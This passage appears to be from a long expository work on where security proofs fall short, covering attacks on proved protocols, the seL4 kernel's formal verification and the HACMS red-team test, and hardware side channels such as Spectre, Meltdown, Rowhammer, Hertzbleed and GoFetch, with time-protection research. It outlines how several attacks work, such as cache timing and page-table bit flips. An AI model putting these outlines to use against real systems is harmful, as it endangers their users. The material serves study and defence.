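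Until 2025, the only protocols known to fail with every real hash function were ones that researchers had designed to fail. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard protocol based on GKR, which companies use. Their attack works when the prover can choose which program to make claims about. The program they chose computes the commitment that its own proof will begin with and hashes it as the verifier would, which gives r before the prover has committed to anything. It then chooses its values so that the error in its false result is zero at r. Like the attack on the 1998 signature scheme, this one depends on giving the system a program that contains the hash function.

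"How to Prove False Statements" also shows that, for any program and any output, someone can write a second program that behaves identically to the first and comes with an accepted proof that it gives that output, whether or not it does. People who choose the program themselves are much safer than people who accept one from the prover. One defence is to use a hash function too complex for the certified programs to compute. This blocks the known attack, but the protocol has still not been proved secure with a real hash function.

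### What the critics and defenders make of this

Koblitz and Menezes have collected dozens of cases in which a definition of security was too weak for the real world. Their longest example concerns TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined a MAC with CBC encryption was secure, and assured readers that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills the last block. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered data by altering ciphertexts and timing the responses, which showed whether the padding or the MAC had failed. A new version of TLS in 2006 made the two failures take nearly the same time. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and colleagues proved that version secure with padding included, on the stated condition that attackers can't tell why a message was rejected. Two years later Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson measured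 the small timing difference that remained and used it in another attack.

People may also start using a scheme in ways its security definition doesn't cover. The standard definition for signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature on a new message. It doesn't rule out Bob creating a key of his own that makes Alice's existing signature look like his. This hardly mattered until people began using signatures to show that something belonged to them. In 2015 researchers found that a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site this way. The developers fixed the protocol before release.

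Yehuda Lindell's 2009 security proof for Bluetooth pairing modeled a slightly different protocol from the real one. To agree on a key, two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with coordinates x and y, and then display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. Lindell's model treated each point as a single object and used all of it to compute the number, but real devices used only x. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and replaces each y with 0. The displayed numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key that the attacker knows.

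Koblitz and Menezes also object to the word "proof" because it discourages people from examining a protocol further. Most people accept a proved theorem without question and don't expect to be able to follow its proof. They would prefer "argument", which people feel entitled to question. They value the work itself, because it makes designers precise and rules out whole categories of attack, but they think it hopeless to capture every side channel in a formal model. A theorem may hold even if half the bits of a key leak, for instance, but nobody can guarantee that a real device leaks no more than half.

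Damgård agrees that every proof concerns a particular model, but he doesn't think this discredits the method, because cryptographers can write a new model that includes what the old one left out, even radiation from the equipment. He also defends features that designers seem to have added only to make a proof work, because such a feature might prevent an attack nobody has noticed. Goldreich's 2006 essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* similarly defends rigorous analysis against criticism from Koblitz and Menezes. He thinks a definition that misses an attack should be replaced with a better one, and that a designer without definitions can rely only on intuition.

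The history of WPA2 supports this reply. Informal reasoning had produced a countermeasure that failed. Researchers then used a better model to show which countermeasures were enough against a large class of attacks, as well as the known ones. None of the attackers in these cases broke the block cipher, forged a MAC or found a loophole in quantum mechanics. Critics selected most of the cases because the systems failed, so the cases can't show how often proved systems fail or whether unproved ones do better.

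A written model lets people find what it omits, but someone still has to look. Anyone could have compared the 2002 model of SSH with the standard and noticed that the length field was missing, yet it took about seven years for someone to turn that omission into an attack. For the WPA2 handshake, it took twelve. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a published proof may make looking seem less urgent, and calling the result an argument instead of a proof might help a little.

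The repairs differ in how much they depend on somebody noticing the next omission. Paterson and Watson described OpenSSH's decryption in more detail, which covered the known attack but limited their theorem to one program. Lo, Curty and Qi let the attacker control the detectors, so they didn't need to describe the detectors at all. Cremers and colleagues similarly assumed that a single repeated counter value reveals the whole key, so they didn't have to model exactly how much damage repetition does. If a system stays secure under such a pessimistic assumption, this kind of repair is safer because it also covers faults in the component that nobody has found yet. It wouldn't have helped with SSH's length field, since a server has to decrypt its own packets and can't let the attacker do it.

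## How the seL4 kernel is proved correct and secure

The safest of those repairs assumed that the attacker fully controls a component, instead of describing how the component behaves. The seL4 proofs make the same assumption about every program that runs on the kernel.

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing limits what it can do to the hardware, so one mistake in it can compromise everything else on the machine. The Linux kernel includes file systems, network code and device drivers, and has millions of lines of code. A microkernel runs these components as ordinary programs instead. The seL4 microkernel contains little more than threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor), separate areas of memory, and a way to pass messages. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

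### Capabilities

Programs request services from a kernel through system calls. seL4 has only six, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that five of them require a capability. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a thread, a page of memory or a message port, with a set of rights over it. A program can't stop a thread, for example, unless it has a capability to that thread.

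seL4 keeps capabilities, its access tokens, in its own memory, and a program refers to one by its position in a table. If the program names an empty position, it gets an error. Some other systems use long secret numbers as access tokens and rely on nobody guessing them. seL4 capabilities don't depend on a secret, so computing power doesn't help anyone forge one.

Capabilities also control memory. To create a thread, a program must have a capability to some free memory, which the kernel turns into the record for the new thread. A hostile program can therefore use up only the memory it has been given.

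### Three descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved functional correctness, which means that the C code does what its specification says and nothing else. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification describes what each system call does, using sets, lists and functions. It has about 4,900 lines.
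- The executable specification describes how the kernel does it, with definite data structures and search procedures. It has about 13,000 lines, which a tool generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is what people actually run. Another tool translates it into about 15,000 lines of logic, following the team's mathematical model of the C language.

The developers could run the Haskell prototype on a simulator and try real programs on it. They didn't ship it, because Haskell programs need supporting software that is much larger than seL4. They rewrote it by hand in C, which also let them make it fast.

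The team then proved two refinements. The first shows that the executable specification allows every behaviour of the C code, and the second shows that the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the executable specification. So the abstract specification allows everything the C code does.

### One system call at three levels

The sixth system call, yield, lets a thread give up the rest of its turn and needs no capability. Suppose threads A and B have priority 5, thread C has priority 3, all three are ready to run, and A yields.

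The 2009 abstract specification requires only that the next thread to run be either a ready thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification keeps a list of ready threads for each priority. It moves thread A to the back of the priority-5 list, searches the lists from the highest priority down, and picks thread B.

In C, each list is a chain of records in memory. Each record contains the addresses of the next record and the previous one. Suppose A's record is at address 1000 and B's is at 2000:

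| Description | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract: running thread | A | A, B, C or idle |
| Executable: priority-5 list | A, B | B, A |
| C: address of the first record | 1000 | 2000 |
| C: next and previous in A's record | 2000, none | none, 2000 |
| C: next and previous in B's record | none, 1000 | 1000, none |

To compare two levels, the prover defines a relation R that holds when a detailed state s correctly represents a more abstract state σ. Here, R requires that following the "next" addresses gives the same list as in the executable specification, and that every "previous" address points back correctly. The prover then shows:

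*If R(σ, s) holds and the detailed system can step from s to s′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

In the example, the C code runs B, which is one of the choices the abstract specification allows. The proof must cover lists of every length and every priority, not just these three threads. Since R holds again after each step, the result covers any sequence of system calls.

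Suppose the programmer forgot to clear the "previous" address in B's record, so it is still 1000. The kernel would pick B as it should, so a test of yield would pass. But when the kernel later removed B from the list, it would follow the old address and make A's record point to itself. The prover would discover the mistake much earlier, because R already fails at the end of the yield.

The example also shows how much the proof's guarantee depends on the specification. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy this part of the abstract specification. Anyone who wants a guarantee about priorities has to read the executable specification, which sets them out.

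### Who the attacker is

Between system calls, the model lets user programs make any change to the memory and registers they can access. Klein and colleagues note that this covers "all possible user behaviours, be they benign, buggy, or malicious". The attacker can therefore be any program, or any group of cooperating programs, making any system calls in any order for any length of time.

This class is even larger than the set of all programs. In the model, a program's next values can be anything, including values that no computer could feasibly calculate, such as the factors of an RSA key. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume any limit on the attacker's computing power or cleverness.

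### Why whole classes of bug disappear

In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and overwrites what lies beyond. Attackers have used such bugs for decades to take over kernels. If seL4's C code contained one, some input would make the kernel change bytes belonging to another object. The abstract specification has no step that makes that change, so the refinement proof would fail.

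The C model also requires a small proof for each use of a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), showing that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned. The team proved that every system call finishes, so no request can make the kernel loop forever.

Use-after-free bugs take more work to exclude. They occur when a program reuses a piece of memory while something still refers to its old contents. Before seL4 reuses memory, it makes one quick check that the capability to that memory has no descendants, meaning no capabilities derived from it. To show that this is enough, the team proved several invariants, which are facts that stay true however the kernel runs:

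1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If a capability refers to an object inside a piece of free memory, it is a descendant of the capability to that memory.
3. If object x refers to object y, then the kernel can find x by starting from y.

If there are no descendants, then no capability refers to anything in that memory (by the second invariant), nothing there is still in use (by the first), and nothing elsewhere still points to it (by the third). The kernel can therefore reuse the memory safely without searching the whole system.

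The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement. The abstract specification can still contain mistakes, but it is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. People can also reason about it without worrying about pointers.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler. In 2013, Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed that need for one 32-bit Arm version without verifying the compiler itself. Their tools take the machine code it produces, work out its effects from a detailed model of Arm instructions, and prove that these match the behaviour of the C code as defined in the earlier proof. If the compiler makes a mistake that changes what the kernel does, the comparison fails.

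This check also protects against a misreading of the C standard, because it compares the machine code with the team's own model of C. It relies on automatic solvers, which offer somewhat less assurance than Isabelle.

### Integrity

A kernel proved to match its specification is only as secure as that specification. The team found two flaws in seL4's specification while preparing a security proof, as Klein and colleagues describe in *Provable Security*. One let a program with a read-only capability to a thread obtain a read-write one. The other let a supposedly read-only capability authorise a change. Both were left over from an earlier idea of how people would use the kernel. The team simplified the design to remove them, and updating the correctness proof took less than a person-week.

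The security theorems start from a policy that divides the system into components and lists what each may do to the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two results that Sewell and colleagues proved in 2011. Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, whatever happens later. Integrity limits what a component can change:

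*If component A is running and the system steps from s to s′, then any object that differs between s and s′ is one that the policy allows A to change.*

Suppose A's only authority over B is the right to send it messages. A can then change B's message buffer and wake B if B is waiting for a message, but can't change the rest of B's memory or anything belonging to a third component. B may still mishandle the message, because integrity doesn't protect against errors in B's own code.

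### Confidentiality and noninterference

Confidentiality is harder to state, because a program can leak a secret without copying it. For example, it might use up some shared resource only when a secret bit is 1. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, therefore compared two possible runs of the same system. They divided the system into partitions, which are groups of components that take turns on the processor, and proved the following for each partition p:

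*Suppose s and s′ agree on everything in p and in the scheduler. If the policy lets the running partition send information to p, suppose they agree on that partition too. Then if s steps to t and s′ steps to t′, t and t′ agree on everything in p.*

Suppose a partition called Vault contains a password and the policy doesn't let it send information to a partition called Game. If two states differ only in the password, the theorem implies that Game ends up the same in both when Vault runs. When Game runs, it starts from the same contents in both states, so it again ends up the same. Even after a million steps, Game's memory doesn't depend on the password. An attacker in Game therefore has no information about the password, just as someone who intercepts a one-time-pad message has no information about what it says.

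This property is called intransitive noninterference. "Intransitive" means that a policy can let information flow from the internet to a malware filter and from the filter to a work partition, but not directly from the internet to the work partition. The theorem doesn't show that the filter recognises malware.

Refinement alone doesn't preserve confidentiality. The 2009 specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, so it allows a kernel that picks thread B when a secret bit is 1 and thread C when it is 0. That kernel would be functionally correct but leak the bit. To prevent such leaks between partitions, Murray and colleagues made the scheduler run partitions in a fixed order, each for a fixed time, so that no partition can influence when another runs.

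The information-flow theorem also has stricter conditions than the integrity theorem. It applies to a single processor core, and it requires that devices not write directly to memory or send interrupts to programs, and that the communication channels between partitions stay fixed while the system runs. It covers information in the kernel's memory but not timing, so a partition that can measure how long operations take may still learn something about other partitions.

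### Effort and defects

Designing, writing and verifying the original kernel took about 25 person-years. The proof accounted for about 20 of these, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Proving integrity afterwards took less than ten person-months, because the team could work from the specification instead of the C code.

The 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

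Student projects and work on an Intel version had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a vulnerability. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero. The first refinement had already exposed the flaws in the design, including missing checks on user-supplied input.

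Every later change to the kernel needs a change to the proof. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But a new kind of single-use capability, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. Careful programming alone would hardly explain the difference, since much the same people wrote both kinds of code.

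### Which versions have proofs

Anyone who compiles seL4 for an arbitrary computer probably gets an unverified kernel. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms that seL4 runs on. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists finished correctness proofs for seven, and each proof applies only with particular settings.

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
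|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | In progress | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | No | No | No |

Heiser (2021) announced a proof for RISC-V machine code in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* includes it, though the project's list doesn't. No version that uses several processor cores at once has a finished proof. A newer version for real-time systems has a proof of its design, but the proof of its C code is still in progress.

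### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out most of the conditions below. The last comes from the security theorems, which apply only to systems that somebody has set up properly.

| Assumption | What it means | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | One program's data stays in the registers when another program starts |
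| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with them | A capability changes although the kernel never altered it |
| Cache management | The kernel correctly updates the processor's stored copies of data and of address translations | A program goes on using memory after losing access to it |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a valid starting state | The invariants are false from the beginning |
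| Kernel memory | The team identified by hand every condition that keeps the kernel's own view of memory consistent | The kernel reads or writes the wrong place |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites memory it shouldn't | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Configuration | The capabilities handed out at the start match the intended policy | An isolated component can write to another's memory |

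The proofs hold whatever user programs do, with an important exception for direct memory access. Many devices copy data straight into memory, at an address set by their driver, without going through the checks that restrict programs. A hostile driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel. Some computers have hardware that restricts devices too, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account, so drivers for these devices need to be verified separately.

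Configuration is difficult because even a modest system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. The team built tools that take a short description of the components and their connections, then generate the starting arrangement and a proof that it matches the description. As of 2018, they had also proved the correctness of a detailed model of the program that creates this arrangement, but not of its actual code.

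Users also have to trust Isabelle and the logic it uses. Isabelle has a small core that checks every step, and a separate program can check its proofs again, so the conditions in the table are a much more likely source of problems than Isabelle or its logic.

### The HACMS exercise

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe how professional attackers, known as the red team, tried to take over a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

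Neither aircraft had verified software at the start. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team took control of the quadcopter in flight and compromised the helicopter in less than an hour.

Each aircraft had a flight computer that kept it in the air and a mission computer that communicated with the ground. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, most of which they had rewritten in a safer language. The other ran ordinary Linux with the camera software.

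The red team then had six weeks to attack. They had the source code and design documents, and had attended design meetings. They also received root (full administrator) access to the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. They couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight from inside it. When they attacked from the partition while the quadcopter was flying, they destroyed only the camera software.

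In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona with people on board while a virus from a USB device and hostile camera software attacked the mission computer. Neither attack affected the flight's safety. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team reported no memory corruption or isolation failures in the verified components and described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

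The claim in DARPA's *HACMS* that attackers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" is too strong. That partition was a virtual machine, and even now no version of seL4 that supports virtual machines has a finished integrity proof. In 2018 the 32-bit Arm version with this support had only a proof of functional correctness. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without a comparable proof, and relied on the mission computer for protection. The argument connecting the kernel's properties to the safety of the whole aircraft was informal.

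The test was useful because of these gaps. Where a theorem applied, it already covered every system call the red team could make, so six more weeks of failed attacks would have added very little. But a mistake in the configuration, the support for virtual machines or the code that handled messages from the camera could have let them out, and skilled attackers with the source code had a reasonable chance of finding one. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* likewise lists finding missed assumptions and interface problems among the purposes of the test.

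For those unproved parts, the result shows only that one team found nothing in six weeks, and a better team might have found something. The rules also excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, so the exercise couldn't show whether the processors behaved as the proofs assume.

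## Hardware and timing beneath verified software

Proving how a program will behave requires a description of the machine that runs it. The seL4 proofs use a model of the processor's instruction set architecture (ISA), the published definition of what each instruction does. The model includes each instruction's effects but not how long the instruction takes.

Loading a number might take a processor one nanosecond if the number is in a cache next to the core, and a hundred if it has to come from main memory. Processors also predict which way a program will branch, start work on that path before the prediction is confirmed, and fetch data that the program hasn't yet requested. Manufacturers leave these details out of the instruction set architecture (ISA) so that they can change them without breaking old programs. Heiser (2019) points out that the ISA is enough for proving functional correctness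 but not for proving anything about timing. The seL4 confidentiality theorem therefore doesn't cover timing.

### Caches and speculation

Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, describes how a spy program can learn about a victim program with which it shares no memory. Suppose a cache has four lines, numbered 0 to 3, and the victim looks up entry 2 of a table because its secret is 2:

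1. The spy reads enough of its own data to fill all four lines.
2. The victim runs and reads entry 2, which replaces the spy's data in line 2.
3. The spy reads its own data again and times each read. Lines 0, 1 and 3 are fast and line 2 is slow, so the secret is 2.

The proof falsely assumes that a program can observe only the registers and memory it can read in the model. A cache-timing attack breaks confidentiality but not integrity, because a cache affects how quickly data arrives but not its value.

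Spectre extends this to secrets that the victim's code should never read. In the earlier example, the processor reads beyond a 100-entry table before it has finished checking i. Suppose the program uses the result to pick an entry from a second table. The attacker first supplies many valid values of i, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a value far out of range, so that the processor reads a secret byte whose value is 83. The processor loads entry 83 of the second table into the cache, and the attacker uses timing to detect that this entry is cached.

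The false premise here is that instructions a program never executes have no effects. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) notes that earlier timing attacks had observed only legitimate computations, so people could judge the risk from the algorithm and its data. Spectre leaks information from computations that, according to the instruction set architecture, never happened. The problem affects every processor that uses speculative execution, regardless of manufacturer.

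In Meltdown, published at the same time, the attacker's program tries to read the kernel's memory. The processor blocks the read, but many Intel models passed the value to the next few instructions before the block took effect, and those instructions could record it in the cache. Moritz Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory this way at about 500 kilobytes a second. The proofs assume that a program gets no information from a read that the hardware blocks. Both attacks only read data, so again they break confidentiality but not integrity, although an attacker could then use a stolen password to change data.

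### Rowhammer

Rowhammer also breaks integrity, by changing bits in memory without writing to them. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells about every 64 milliseconds. Reading one row repeatedly between refreshes can drain enough charge from neighbouring rows to flip their bits. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, in some cases with only 139,000 reads.

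In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien at Google used such errors to take over a Linux machine. Their program filled memory with page tables, the records the processor uses to determine which memory each program may access, then hammered until a bit flipped in one of its own entries. For example, a flip might change an entry that points to page 0110 so that it points to page 0100. If page 0100 holds another of the program's page tables, the program can then edit that table to give itself access to all of memory.

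The seL4 theorems on correctness, integrity and confidentiality all assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. This assumption is false, and a flipped bit in a page table or a capability can give a program access that the kernel never granted. Andrew Kwong and colleagues later showed that an attacker can use Rowhammer to read memory as well as change it. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored next to it, and Kwong's team used the pattern of flips to recover a signing key from an SSH server.

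Manufacturers responded with memory that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows. In 2020 researchers found access patterns that got around this on 13 of 42 modules. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules it tested from one manufacturer.

### Code that runs in constant time

Cryptographers have long known that timing can reveal keys. A simple program for raising a number to a secret power squares a running result for every bit of the key and does an extra multiplication when the bit is 1, so the total time depends on how many 1s the key contains. A constant-time program always does the multiplication and then uses arithmetic instead of a branch to choose which result to keep.

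Researchers can prove that code follows this discipline. The proof shows that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and access the same memory addresses in the same order. The seL4 confidentiality proof compares two states in a similar way. José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues automated such proofs for existing cryptographic libraries in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (2016). The proof rules out any effect of the secret on running time only under the assumption that time depends solely on those branches and addresses.

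Hertzbleed, which Yingchen Wang and colleagues published in 2022, showed that this assumption is false on many Intel and AMD processors. These processors lower their clock speed when they use too much power, and their power use depends on the data they process. Two runs can therefore execute the same instructions in the same number of clock cycles and still take different amounts of time. Wang's team attacked SIKE about six weeks before Castryck and Decru broke its mathematics. They sent ciphertexts that filled the computation with zeros whenever two neighbouring key bits differed. Processing zeros takes less power, so the server answered slightly faster. Over a network, the team recovered the whole key from one constant-time implementation in 36 hours and from another in 89 hours.

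GoFetch (2024), by Boru Chen and colleagues, exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors that inspects data as it arrives from memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored there. The attacker chooses inputs that make some intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the key is right, then checks the cache. Chen's team recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key in under an hour and also obtained keys for Kyber and Dilithium, the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The prefetcher breaks the premise that a value affects the cache only if the program uses it as an address.

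Both attacks break confidentiality, although anyone who steals a signing key can then forge signatures. The attacked programs followed the constant-time rules, and a proof that they did would still be valid, because it concerns branches and memory addresses. On Apple's M3, a program can set a bit that turns the prefetcher off, but the M1 and M2 have no equivalent.

### Time protection in seL4

Rewriting every program to avoid leaks is impractical, and it wouldn't stop a malicious program from leaking a secret on purpose. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Protection* that the kernel should prevent leaks between programs whether or not they cooperate. They built an experimental version of seL4 that separates domains (the partitions of the confidentiality proof) in the hardware's hidden state as well as in memory.

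The kernel divides the larger caches between domains by page colouring. A memory address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, so two pages compete for space only if their addresses map to the same part, called a colour. A cache of size S with w lines in each set has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. The Arm board that Ge's team used has a 1 MiB cache with 16 lines per set and 4 KiB pages, which gives 16 colours. If Vault gets pages of eight colours and Game gets pages of the other eight, neither can displace the other's data.

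The kernel itself also needs to be divided between domains. Ge's team had one program send a message by choosing which system call to make, while another monitored which of the kernel's instructions were in the cache. This channel carried 395 bits a second. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak to almost nothing.

The small caches inside a core can't be coloured this way. On the team's Intel Haswell processor, the formula gives the 32 KiB data cache just one colour. The kernel therefore flushes these caches, along with the branch predictor and other state inside the core, whenever it switches domains. But flushing takes longer if the outgoing domain has modified more data, so the length of the switch can leak information. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed since the switch began, 58.8 microseconds on Haswell. It also blocks each domain's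 devices from interrupting another domain's turn.

In one test, a spy program on another core watched GnuPG decrypt with ElGamal. It could see each squaring operation in the cache, and the gaps between squarings revealed the private key. The ElGamal reduction doesn't cover this attack, since the attacker it models never shares a processor with the receiver. With colouring, the spy detected nothing. Most benchmark programs slowed by less than 2% on Haswell, and waiting after each switch added at most 0.7%.

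One leak remained on Haswell, at about 0.05 bits per observation. At that rate, a cooperating sender could pass a 256-bit key to the spy in roughly 5,000 observations. Turning off the data prefetcher removed most of the leak, and Ge and colleagues suspect that the prefetcher keeps state that no instruction can clear.

### Processors that can't forget

Other mainstream processors had the same problem. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) found leaks on Intel's Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake and Arm's Cortex-A9, A53 and A57, even after using every flushing operation the hardware provided. Flushing reduced one leak on the A57 only from 6 bits per symbol to 2.8. Intel later added controls on branch prediction in response to Spectre, but Heiser still found a small leak through Skylake's branch history.

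Sison writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm platforms in this research had no way to flush many parts of the core, and none had hardware support for waiting until a fixed time. The x86 processors also couldn't flush the innermost cache without emptying all the others, which is slow. Ge's team had to push old data out of the innermost cache by reading a whole buffer, which depends on undocumented details of how the cache chooses what to replace.

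Researchers at ETH Zurich instead added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V core. It resets all the hidden state inside the core and then waits until a set time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, report that it takes 0.4% more silicon and adds no delay beyond that of flushing the data cache. Simple cores are easier to protect, but Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, closed the timing channels of the OpenC910, a much more complex core, with a 1% loss of speed. So the missing support doesn't seem to require much more silicon or slow the core much. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add fence.t to the ISA.

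### Proving that time protection works

A proof that modelled every cache and predictor exactly would be far too complicated, and manufacturers don't publish the details it would need. Buckley and colleagues make a pessimistic assumption instead, as Lo, Curty and Qi did for photon detectors. Their model splits the hidden state into a part the kernel can flush, a part it can partition between domains, and the clock.

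Suppose a program called Vault holds a password that must not leak to another program, Game. While Vault runs, the model allows the password to affect everything in the core, all of Vault's cache colours and the current time. When switching to Game, the kernel flushes the core to fixed contents and waits until a fixed time. Vault's colours may still depend on the password, but Game can't observe them. Game therefore starts in the same observable state whatever the password is.

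This works only if the kernel doesn't access Game's memory while serving Vault. Even reading it would change Game's part of the cache. The prover must therefore show that every address the kernel touches for a domain belongs to that domain, apart from a little shared kernel data that needs separate treatment. The order of accesses doesn't matter, because the proof covers all possible orders. Buckley and colleagues proved in Isabelle that any kernel with this property, a correct switching procedure and suitable hardware still preserves confidentiality when the model includes the hidden state and the clock.

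Work on the proof also exposed a mistake in Ge's version of seL4, which read its shared data into the cache at every switch to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this without knowing the cache's replacement policy. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports later measurements by Varun Sethu in which a similar technique, applied to memory shared between domains, leaked.

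Nobody has yet proved that seL4 itself has the required property. The team first changed the kernel's abstract specification to record every address the kernel touched. Many existing proofs rely on an operation changing nothing, so they broke when even a read changed the record. After many repairs, more than 685 proofs were still broken, and the team abandoned the approach. Funding had also run out. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, work restarted in January 2025 with money from a German government agency.

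The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel never leaves it. Liang tried it on two small operations in the C code, looking up a capability and updating it. He completed the main proofs by assuming that the corresponding facts hold in the more abstract descriptions, but left one proof about the update unfinished. In September 2026, Sison reported that the proof for the abstract specification was in progress and that work on the C code had begun.

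Even the finished theorem would apply only to a single core and to domains that never communicate. One-way communication is difficult because the receiver changes the cache when it reads shared memory, and the sender can detect that change. Copying the data between separate buffers at each switch prevents this, but Sison reports an overhead of 19–34% per page.

The fixed waiting time must also be long enough for the slowest possible switch, or the overrun will leak information. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues are rebuilding the method for calculating such worst-case times (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026), and are still working out how long individual instructions can take.

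### Contracts between hardware and software

When Meltdown and Spectre became public, Intel described the affected devices as "operating as designed". In Healthcare Innovation's *Meltdown-Spectre amplifies call for new hardware-software contract* (2018), Heiser paraphrases this as Intel saying that it had kept to a contract it wrote itself, and that any problem with the contract was the customer's. His paraphrase is fair, since the ISA never required that refused reads leave no trace.

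In *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and Heiser proposed adding such guarantees to the ISA. In essence, the operating system must be able to partition or reset all shared hidden state. A manufacturer could guarantee this without revealing how its predictors work.

Marco Guarnieri and colleagues defined a more detailed kind of contract in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). A contract lists what each run of a program may reveal, such as the branches it takes and the addresses it accesses. A processor satisfies the contract if, whenever two runs have the same list, an attacker who watches the caches can't tell the runs apart. Programmers then need to prove only that the list for their program doesn't depend on its secrets.

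Constant-time proofs implicitly rely on a contract that lists only the branches and addresses of normal execution as possible leaks. Processors vulnerable to Spectre don't satisfy it. They might satisfy a weaker contract that also lists the addresses accessed after a wrong guess, but the table-reading program can't be proved secure under that contract unless the programmer adds an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check.

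Someone must still show that a given processor satisfies its contract. Zilong Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 for three small open-source RISC-V processors. Intel's designs are secret, so Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues looked for violations by running random programs on its processors, and found several.

### A proof from the lamp to the processor

Andres Erbsen and colleagues removed the assumption that the processor follows its ISA, for one very small system. In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), they built a controller that switches a lamp on or off in response to network commands. A single theorem, checked by the proof assistant Coq, covers the application, its device drivers, the compiler and the design of a pipelined RISC-V processor. The controller operates the lamp only as the specification allows, whatever packets an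 attacker sends.

The compiler proof and the processor proof use the same mathematical description of RISC-V. An error in that description would not invalidate the theorem about the whole system, because the description is used only in intermediate steps of the argument. With seL4, by contrast, an error in the processor model could invalidate the guarantee.

The software is only a few hundred lines long and runs on one core, with no operating system and no separate programs to keep apart. The theorem covers which inputs and outputs occur and in what order, but not exactly when, so it wouldn't rule out a timing leak. The methods, as Erbsen's team used them, are far from able to produce a comparable proof for a phone's processor and everything that runs on it.

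### What stays physical

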